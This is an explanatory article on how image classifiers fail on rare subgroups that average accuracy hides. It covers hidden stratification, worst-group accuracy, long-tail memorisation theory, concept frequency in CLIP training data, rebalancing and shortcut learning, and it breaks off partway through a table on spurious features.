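# Rare-subgroup failures of image classifiers and how to detect them before deployment

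## What a rare subgroup is and how average accuracy hides its errors

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "car" or "truck". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail on one rare kind of image. Developers can now use several families of evaluation methods to look for such failures before deployment.

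Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DIALER*, measured a clear example in street video. They studied edge video analytics, where a small computer near the camera does the recognition. They cropped people and vehicles from footage in four driving datasets and ran a compact vision model that sorted the crops into six classes. Overall accuracy was 88.8%. The model correctly classified 98.4% of cars and 95.5% of people, but only 73.1% of buses, 67.2% of motorcycles, 66.8% of bicycles and 53.8% of trucks. It labelled 41.0% of the trucks as cars, but only 0.5% of the cars as trucks. The errors on the four weak classes have little effect on overall accuracy because each class made up less than 10% of the objects in each video stream, while cars made up 52.0% to 77.8% and people 11.6% to 35.1%.

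Trucks and bicycles are rare classes that the test set labels, so breaking accuracy down by class reveals the problem. A rare subgroup can also sit inside a single class, where that breakdown doesn't reveal its errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examines a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. The network found 98.1% of the 643 fractures. A radiologist on the team then sorted the fractures by location and appearance, which the original labels did not record. The network detected 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures the radiologist described as subtle. Cervical fractures were only 13% of the cases, but at these rates they account for about seven of the twelve fractures the network missed.

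Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains distinct, unlabelled subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) gives the same explanation for why medical systems that do well on average fail on particular patients, and adds that these failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

### How training and testing work

Training starts from a large set of images that people have labelled with the right class. The classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, turns the pixels of an image into a probability for every class, by way of millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function scores each answer: the less probability the network gives to the correct label, the higher the loss. The training procedure changes the weights in small steps to bring down the average loss over all training examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto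 and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out this goal under its technical name, empirical risk minimisation. It amounts to

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the weights, $\ell$ the loss and $n$ the number of training images. This is ordinary training. Every image has the same weight in the sum, so a subgroup that supplies one image in a hundred supplies one term in a hundred.

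A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new images. Developers therefore test it on a held-out set of labelled images not used in training. Accuracy can drop more from training to test for some groups than for others. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and split the images into four groups by hair colour and gender. Gender is a spurious attribute here because it correlates with hair colour in the data but does not determine it. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The trained network classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. On held-out images, its accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in its worst group.

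Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a subgroup that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set. The test set then has few images that could reveal the classifier's errors on that subgroup.

A zero-shot classifier does without labelled training images for the task at hand. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. In training, the two networks process a large batch of images together with the texts that accompanied them. The procedure adjusts both so that the embedding of each image moves close to that of its own text and away from the other texts in the batch. To build a classifier, a user only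 has to write one description per class, such as "a photo of a truck". CLIP then picks the class whose description has the closest embedding. *DEFTS* (2026) writes the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i}\ F_v(I)^{\top} F_t(T_i),$$

where $F_v(I)$ is the embedding of the image and $F_t(T_i)$ that of the description of class $i$, both scaled to length one. CLIP reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, using none of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. The method brings its own way to fail a class, since the description may be at fault. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the bare word "crane" fits both.

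### Subgroups, slices, systematic errors and outliers

A subgroup is a set of images that share something a person can describe, such as "blond men", "cars in snow" or "cervical hip fractures". It may be a whole class, part of one, or a group that cuts across classes, like photographs taken at night. A slice is the part of a test set that an evaluation method singles out, and it may not match a true subgroup. Usage varies between papers, and in *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) use "slice" for any group of examples that share an attribute. They count a classifier as underperforming on a slice when its accuracy there is lower than on all other images by more than a chosen margin, which they set at ten percentage points when they trained models for their experiments.

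In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) set two conditions for a systematic error. The classifier must be likely to misclassify members of the subgroup, and a large share of those members must have in common a concept that a human can recognise. Trucks in street video meet both conditions. The second is needed because anyone can group all the misclassified images in a test set and report an error rate of 100%, though the images might have nothing in common except the errors.

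An outlier is a single atypical image with few or no similar images in the training data. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the ImageNet mistakes of a network with three billion parameters and attributed 7.9% of the genuine ones to "non-prototypical" examples, such as a stove so unusual that the network classified it as a hamper. Outliers can be hard to distinguish from members of a rare subgroup. We can't tell from the test set alone whether an odd stove is an isolated case or the only example in the set of a design that is common in another country.

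### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose that subgroups divide a test set completely and without overlap. If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the images and the classifier's error rate on it is $e_g$, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_{g} p_g\, e_g .$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 10,000 images, 100 of which belong to a rare subgroup. If it is right on 60% of the subgroup and 99.5% of the other images, its overall accuracy is about 99.1%. If the same classifier is then used where the subgroup makes up 20% of the images, and its accuracy on each group stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to 91.6%.

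| | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: subgroup | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points |
| Test set: all other images | 99% | 0.5% | 0.495 points |
| **Test set: total** | | | **0.9 points (accuracy 99.1%)** |
| In use: subgroup | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
| In use: all other images | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| **In use: total** | | | **8.4 points (accuracy 91.6%)** |

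The same classifier now makes more than nine times as many errors per image. Its test accuracy could hardly have revealed the problem, because it would have been 98.5% if the classifier had failed on all 100 subgroup images and 99.5% if it had classified them all correctly. People usually attribute a difference of about one percentage point to a slightly better or worse model.

Such shifts are common. Metzen and colleagues point out that very rare subgroups can suddenly become much more frequent when conditions change. At a depot where half the vehicles are trucks and half are cars, a camera with the accuracies Ryu and colleagues measured would classify about 76% of vehicles correctly.

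The obvious remedy is to report the weakest subgroup separately. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, give the usual definition of worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}_g .$$

Worst-group accuracy in the worked example is 60%. Pan and colleagues also use adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the subgroup accuracies, which is just under 80% here. Sagawa and colleagues show that the highest average loss over all possible mixtures of a set of groups equals the loss on the worst group. The same holds for accuracy, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest component. So this classifier's average accuracy can't fall below 60%, however the mix of subgroups changes, provided that the list of subgroups is complete and the kind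 of images within each subgroup stays the same.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the data. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) demonstrates that it tends to fall as the number of groups grows, especially when each group has few examples, because one group that is hard or scores low by chance is enough to lower it. Two worst-group accuracies are comparable only if they use the same list of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* suggests averaging over the few worst groups to make the measure more stable.

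### Errors that no classifier could avoid

A mismatch between the classifier's answer and the test label can be the classifier's fault, as assumed so far, but it can also arise because the image is ambiguous or the label is wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues found all three in ImageNet. Their network classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle, which was an error. Another picture labeled "dough" showed an unbaked bagel, and the network answered "bagel"; reasonable people could defend either answer. A third picture was labeled "bee" and the network answered "fly", which was correct because the insect was a bee-fly, a kind of fly. Of 676 apparent mistakes, the reviewers judged 378 to be real and the other 298 to be correct or unclear answers or the result of a faulty label.

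Wrong labels are common even in the most widely used test data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels incorrect. Label errors can also cluster in particular subgroups. Eyuboglu and colleagues list noisy labels, along with rarity and spurious correlation, as a common reason for poor results on a slice. In a public set of limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, only 60% of the cases in which a radiologist saw degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The network they trained also did badly on that subgroup, but its low score may reflect the labels as much as the network.

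Ambiguous images cause some errors that no amount of training can remove. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) work with the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ belongs to the first. The best possible classifier picks the likelier class and is wrong with probability $\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}$. The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all images. If blurred crops of a certain kind show a truck 70% of the time and a van otherwise, every classifier that sees only the crop will be wrong on at least 30% of them.

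Metzen and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a systematic error. For a subgroup $z$ and a classifier $f$ they compute

$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_{\mathcal{B}}(z),$$

where $R_f(z)$ is the classifier's risk, meaning its average loss on the subgroup, and $R_{\mathcal{B}}(z)$ is the unavoidable risk, which would remain even for an ideal classifier that knew the true class probabilities. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, both are error rates. Subgroups at the top of the ranking by $R(z)$ count as systematic errors if the value is high enough. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, use a close relative that they call regret, and they explain what goes wrong without the subtraction: one group with a very high unavoidable risk can dominate the worst-group criterion, and a training method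 that follows the criterion will then attend to that group whatever happens to the others.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of pictures taken in near darkness and 15% of pictures taken in snow, while an ideal classifier would be wrong on 28% and 1%. Worst-group accuracy is then the accuracy on the dark pictures, but better training could reduce the error rate there by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for the snow pictures.

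The unavoidable part of the error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true class probabilities. Disagreement among people is a natural substitute, but Ushio and colleagues describe how it can mislead. Around 50 people labelled each image in one well-known dataset of small photographs, and the Bayes error estimated from their votes was higher than the error rate an existing network had already achieved. The estimate must have been too high, since the Bayes error is the lowest error rate possible. The voters saw the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels were based on the full-size versions, so the votes overstated how ambiguous the images were. Metzen and colleagues avoid the estimate by using only subgroups in which the class of every image should be beyond dispute. They take the unavoidable error there to be close to zero and use the measured error rate directly.

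There is some direct evidence that much of the error on trucks in street video was avoidable. Ryu and colleagues added a small correction module that works on the embedding the model already computed, and truck accuracy rose from 53.8% to 71.5%. Part of the gain may come from classifying more doubtful cases as trucks, since their full system lost 0.8 points of accuracy on cars, which are far more numerous.

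## Why very large training sets still leave subgroups rare

If a developer collects ten times as much training data from the same source, the larger set should contain about ten times as many images of every subgroup already covered. It will also contain subgroups that the smaller set missed, many of them with only one image. Whether these rare subgroups make up a large share of the data depends on how unequal the subgroups are in size.

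Networks fit nearly all their training images, even outliers and mislabeled ones, although the classical view of learning is that this doesn't help on new images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical explanation. He argues that natural data has a long tail, meaning many kinds of image that each occur rarely but together make up a sizeable share. A network can do well on the tail only if it fits such images one by one.

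### The cost of leaving a single example unfitted

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird pictures, for instance, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some against the sky. A subpopulation is like a subgroup, except that its members need not share a feature that a person could describe. He cites an earlier analysis of SUN, a collection of labelled scenes in which the number of examples per object class has a long tail. Within the classes "bus" and "person", the frequency of different patterns of visible parts also has a long tail.

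Suppose a training set has $n$ images drawn at random from $N$ subpopulations. All images in a subpopulation have the same label, but for many subpopulations that label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, so the training procedure needs at least one example. Some subpopulations supply many training images, some none, and some exactly one, which Feldman calls a singleton. If a classifier gets a singleton right, it will probably get new images from the same subpopulation right too, and the same holds for getting it wrong. Misclassifying a singleton therefore adds roughly its subpopulation's share of all images to the error rate. That share is unknown, but its average can be calculated for subpopulations that appear exactly once.

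This leads to a lower bound on the error of any training procedure $A$:

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{errn}_S(A,1)\big].$$

On the left is the expected error rate on new images. The term $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any procedure could reach with $n$ training images. The quantity $\mathrm{errn}_S(A,1)$ is the number of singletons in the training set $S$ that the trained classifier gets wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the training sets that might have been drawn. The price per singleton is

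$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency weighted by that chance.

This form of the bound assumes that a classifier's answer on one image carries over to the whole subpopulation. Where it carries over only in part, Feldman multiplies the added error by a factor between 0 and 1. He proves that the carry-over is strong for certain linear classifiers, and argues by analogy that deep networks are likely to behave similarly.

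His main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training images, about 17% of the training images are singletons, meaning each is the only example of its subpopulation. Each singleton that the classifier gets wrong adds about $0.47/n$ to the error rate, where $n$ is the number of training images, or one extra mistake in every 106,000 new images. Because there are thousands of singletons, a procedure that only guesses on them ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error when there are ten equally common classes. That lowest possible error is about 15%, and it comes from subpopulations missing from the training set, which supply about 17% of new images. A guess among ten classes is wrong nine times out of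 ten.

More data helps a great deal if the list of subpopulations is fixed. With ten times as many images of the same 50,000 subpopulations, the share of singletons falls from 17% to about 2%. The share hardly falls if the larger training set also includes more subpopulations from the tail. For 5 million images and 5 million subpopulations, the same calculation gives 14%, and for 500 million of each, 12%. The argument therefore depends on whether larger sets of real images continue to add rare subpopulations, which has to be measured.

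### Why a useful rare image and a mislabelled one look alike

Only some singletons are worth fitting. Feldman illustrates this with a mixture of two kinds of subpopulation, shown here for 10,000 training images. Half of all images come from 5,000 "atypical" subpopulations, each making up 1 in 10,000 images. The other half come from 50 million "outlier" subpopulations, each making up 1 in 100 million. The training set will contain about 1,840 atypical singletons and about 5,000 outliers. Fitting an atypical singleton can correct the prediction for one new image in 10,000. Fitting an outlier makes practically no difference, because another image from its subpopulation will almost never appear.

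A developer who knew the frequencies could exclude the outliers from training. But the training set contains only one image and one label for each case, whether it is useful or an outlier, so the only way to be sure of fitting the 1,840 useful cases is to fit all 6,840.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled image belongs to a subpopulation with many other training images, the classifier can learn the right label from those, and fitting the wrong one is unnecessary or even harmful. If it is the only one of its kind, the training set has no other evidence about its label. Feldman shows that fitting it is still the best policy as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other, and that the added error from not fitting it shrinks in proportion to that margin. Labels usually meet this condition, even in ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues counted about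 12% of validation labels as wrong, though the margin may be smaller for unusual images than for typical ones.

A filter that discards training images with high loss will remove the only examples of rare subgroups along with the label errors.

### Memorisation and influence scores

Feldman's bound rests on an idealised model of data, so it needed a test on real networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used two scores for this. The first measures how far a classifier's answer on a training image depends on that image having been in the training set:

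$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier that procedure $A$ produces, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the initial weights. A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the network can learn to classify it correctly from the other bee pictures. A score near 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if it was trained on that image, and in this technical sense it has memorised the label.

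The influence score applies the same comparison to a test image $x'_j$ with label $y'_j$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

Calculating these scores directly would mean leaving out each image in turn and retraining many times, which comes to millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For any image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not:

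$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}_i = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i\in I_k] \;-\; \Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i\notin I_k],$$

where $I_k$ is the random subset for network $h_k$. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet subsets, so each image was in about 1,400 of them and missing from about 600. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second classify it correctly, its score is 0.75. The same networks yield the scores for all images at once. One side effect is that a subgroup with two or three images in the full set is often down to one in a subset, so the estimates describe a somewhat smaller training set than the real one.

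On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed those images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. So the memorised images, which included outliers and label errors, on the whole improved test accuracy more than randomly chosen images did.

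They then looked for pairs in which a test image depended on a memorised training image of the same class, with an influence score of at least 0.15. The long-tail theory predicts that there are many such pairs and that most of the test images in them depend on only one training image.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,641 | 1,015 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 1,462 (2.92% of the test set) | 888 (8.88%) |
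| Of these, dependent on a single training image | 1,298 | 774 |

Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after removing the training images in the pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000). Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the dependent test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The dependent test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the other test images.

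Some of this effect is an artefact of how people built the datasets. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of those. But more than 80% of the influence scores were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the two images looked very similar without coming from the same series, as one would expect of two members of a rare subgroup.

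The scores take too much computation for routine checks. Feldman and Zhang tried training the full network once and then retraining only its last layer on the subsets. This shortcut found 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100, where the full method found 18,099, which suggests that most memorisation takes place in the earlier layers. Influence functions, another shortcut, use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example, without retraining. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report that several groups found these estimates to agree poorly with real leave-one-out results, apparently more so in larger and deeper networks. They recommend retraining wherever there is enough computing power. An influence score can only be calculated for images in the test set, so it can't reveal a subgroup that is missing from that set.

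### What happens when training limits memorisation

If accuracy on the tail depends on memorising single examples, any technique that restricts memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups. Three common techniques restrict memorisation. Regularisation penalises complex solutions during training. Compression shrinks a network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that no single training example has more than a small effect on the outcome, and developers use it to protect the people whose data they train on.

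Feldman calculated the cost for groups that share one training set, assuming ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a procedure whose memorisation scores never exceed 0.5:

| | Subpopulations | Training images | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group with fewer images | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
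| Group with more variety | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The same restriction costs the smaller group and the more varied group more than twice as much as the large one.

An experiment by Papernot and colleagues, which Feldman cites, indicates how large the effect is in practice. They trained the same models with and without differential privacy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without. Privacy more than doubled the error rate in both cases. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot later found that the images only the private models got wrong were outliers or atypical examples. Other researchers compared subgroups directly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, and Hooker and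 colleagues found that compression reduced accuracy unevenly. Feldman expects better techniques to recover some of the accuracy lost to privacy, but not all of it.

Arpit and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They used several forms of regularisation to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and accuracy on real test images hardly fell. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their correctly labelled training images almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was 78% at most, so they must have memorised a good deal. With the only two methods that stopped slightly short of a perfect fit, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels. I find that reply convincing as far as it goes, but two methods are not much evidence.

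Developers often compress a network late in development so that it fits on a device, and subgroup results measured before compression may not hold for the released version.

### Counting concepts in web-scale data

CLIP and similar models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. In 2024, two groups counted examples to check whether even rare things appear often enough in datasets of this size.

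In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly class names and nouns from captions. They searched for each concept in the captions of a training set and used a program to tag what each image shows. They counted an image for a concept only if both its caption and its tags matched, because in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and image had no concept in common.

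In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) used only captions. They asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, so that a search for "sneaker" also found "running shoes", and collected every caption that contained one of them. They then used a second language model to remove captions that meant something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers. This method misses anything visible in an image but absent from its caption. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure its overall accuracy, since nobody has labelled the training data.

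Despite these differences, both groups found a long tail. In the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues examined, more than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset. Concept frequencies in four datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million images, also correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97, so switching to a different web collection will not usually help with a rare concept.

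Accuracy tended to be higher for classes that appeared more often in the training data. Parashar and colleagues noted that CLIP models reached 60% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet as a whole but less than 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake. The link to frequency is indirect for CLIP because OpenAI has not released its training data. The OpenCLIP models were trained on public data, so Parashar and colleagues could compare accuracy with the class counts, and they found a strong correlation.

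Udandarao and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, across CLIP models with different designs and training sets. To test whether this was because common concepts have more training images that resemble the test images, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million and retrained. Accuracy dropped considerably, but the relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

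The "Let It Wag!" test set contains about 130,000 images of the 290 concepts that were rarest across the training sets, including the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap appeared to narrow for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since many of the rare concepts are animal species that are hard to tell from their relatives.

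### What a log-linear relation implies

The relation can be written as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = a + b\,\log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of training images that show the concept and $b$ is the gain from ten times as many. To gain $\Delta$ percentage points, a developer has to multiply $f$ by $10^{\Delta/b}$. Suppose that $b$ is 10 points and that a model is right 30% of the time on a concept with 1,000 images. Reaching 40% then takes 10,000 images, 50% takes 100,000 and 60% takes a million. The first ten points cost 9,000 extra images and the last ten cost 900,000.

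The formula also shows why a larger dataset with the same mix does little to narrow the accuracy gap between concepts. If every concept becomes $k$ times as frequent, every accuracy rises by the same $b\log_{10}k$. In this example, accuracy is 30 points higher for a concept with 100,000 images than for one with 100, and a tenfold increase in data leaves that gap unchanged.

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line past 100%, so accuracy on common concepts must level off at some point, and accuracy on rare ones can then catch up. There is a sign of this in results from Parashar and colleagues, who tested the same OpenCLIP design after training on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.0% on the more frequent 80% of ImageNet classes and from 55.2% to 61.0% on the rarest 20%, so the gap shrank from 9.6 to 7.0 points.

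### Larger collections since 2024

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so only the number of different images varied. For their largest model, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs reduced the zero-shot error on ImageNet only from 25.6% to 24.9%. The gains were larger on tests of cultural diversity. For example, the error in identifying where in the world a household photograph came from fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

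The gain was much smaller when the task was to recognise the object. On Dollar Street, a collection of household items from homes at different income levels, the zero-shot error fell from 48.6% to 47.4%. The disparity in accuracy between income levels stayed about the same, at 32.2 with 1 billion pairs, 33.0 with 10 billion and 32.1 with 100 billion.

Wang and colleagues also tested quality filters, which discard image-caption pairs that an existing model scores as poorly matched. Filtering with CLIP improved results on standard Western-centred benchmarks but worsened them on the culturally diverse ones. Because such a filter relies on an existing model, it may well discard good images of things that model doesn't recognise.

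### Curation and retrieval

A developer can also change the mix, for example by capping the number of images per concept. MetaCLIP, a reconstruction of CLIP's data collection, uses about 500,000 search phrases and keeps at most 20,000 images for each. Parashar and colleagues found from its statistics that the average phrase has only about 1,200 images and more than half have fewer than 50. A cap removes images of common concepts, but it can't add images of rare ones that aren't on the web.

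Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, both cut the head and repeat the tail. They group the training images into clusters by visual similarity and draw from cluster $i$, which has $c_i$ images, a number of samples

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\; T,$$

where $T$ is the total they want and $\alpha$ controls the balance. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the frequency in Feldman's formula.) A value of 1 amounts to random sampling and 0 makes all clusters equal. They obtained the best results with 0.2. A cluster of a million images then supplies about four times as many samples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many.

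With the same data and the same amount of training, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 36.2% to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. The experiment is stronger evidence than the counts that frequency itself matters, because Liang and colleagues changed how often the model trained on rare images and kept the test the same. They also compared their longest run with other models of the same design:

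| Model | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.3% | 37.9% | 30.4 points |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-400M) | 67.1% | 39.1% | 28.0 points |
| HQ-CLIP (filtered data, generated captions) | 70.6% | 38.2% | 32.4 points |
| MetaCLIP | 70.8% | 46.5% | 24.3 points |
| Liang and colleagues, longest run | 72.6% | 52.0% | 20.6 points |

These gaps exceed the 20-point maximum that Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024. HQ-CLIP and MetaCLIP have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by more than eight points on the rare concepts, so someone choosing between them on ImageNet accuracy would miss the difference.

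Resampling can also lower accuracy on some subgroups. Compared with training on a random half of the data, the method of Liang and colleagues raised accuracy on a bird species test from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered it on a car model test from 83.7% to 74.7%. Car accuracy probably fell because cars are common on the web, so the method kept fewer images of them and more of rarer things. Developers who rebalance a training set therefore need to check the subgroups on which the classifier used to do well.

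Rebalancing has nonetheless become common practice. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an openly documented model for images and text, trained on a rebalanced set of 85 million images. The model's developers matched each image to the nearest entries in a list of concepts and gave images with rare concepts a higher chance of selection.

Retrieval takes fewer resources and suits a developer who already knows which classes matter. Parashar and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that mention each class, took 500 images per class, and trained a small linear classifier on top of the frozen model. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on the frequent classes and by 3.7 on the rarest fifth. Averaged over nine datasets, however, the frequent classes gained 6.8 points and the rare ones 3.5, so the gap widened. On the same nine datasets, replacing each class name with its most common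 synonym, such as "ATM" for "cash machine", helped the rare classes more than retrieval did. They gained 4.4 points and the frequent ones 2.1, so part of the weakness on rare classes evidently came from the names used to describe them.

*Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) shows that images retrieved from LAION-400M for a given task are also spread very unevenly across the task's classes. It therefore proposes choosing new images to label from the under-represented classes first.

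The problem has persisted since the models of 2024. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) find that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, still have trouble with rare objects. They attribute this to how few such objects appear in the training data. They improved results on two benchmarks with an add-on module that leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

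All these counts treat concepts one at a time, but a subgroup can be a rare combination of common things. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines this case with synthetic images that each show an ImageNet class together with some other concept. The measure of rarity is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

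which is low when two concepts appear together less often than their separate frequencies would suggest. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, and the accuracy gap was 18%. Cars and snow may both be plentiful in a training set while cars in snow are scarce, and a count of either concept alone would not reveal it.

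## How classifiers come to rely on features that fail the minority

A classifier can fail on a subgroup even when its class has plenty of training images. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that misclassify a cow on a beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In shortcut learning, a network learns a rule that works on most of the training data but is not the one the developer intended. The rule usually relies on a spurious attribute, here the grass. More data of the same kind doesn't help much, because most cows in large collections stand on grass too.

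### Why the average favours a spurious attribute

Pan and colleagues analyse a simple model with two features. One reflects the true class, such as the shape of a bird, and the other reflects a spurious attribute, such as the background. Both are noisy. The separability $m$ of a feature measures how far apart its two typical values lie compared with the noise. The classifier adds the two features and gives the spurious one a relative weight $\tau$. If the two classes are equally common and equally tied to the background, its accuracy is

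$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\pm} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m_1$ belongs to the shape and $m_2$ to the background. The plus sign applies to images where the background fits the label and the minus sign to images where it misleads.

Suppose that both separabilities are 2 and that the background fits the label in 95% of images. The average is highest when $\tau$ is about 0.55:

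| | Background ignored ($\tau = 0$) | Best average ($\tau \approx 0.55$) |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits (95% of images) | 92.1% | 97.3% |
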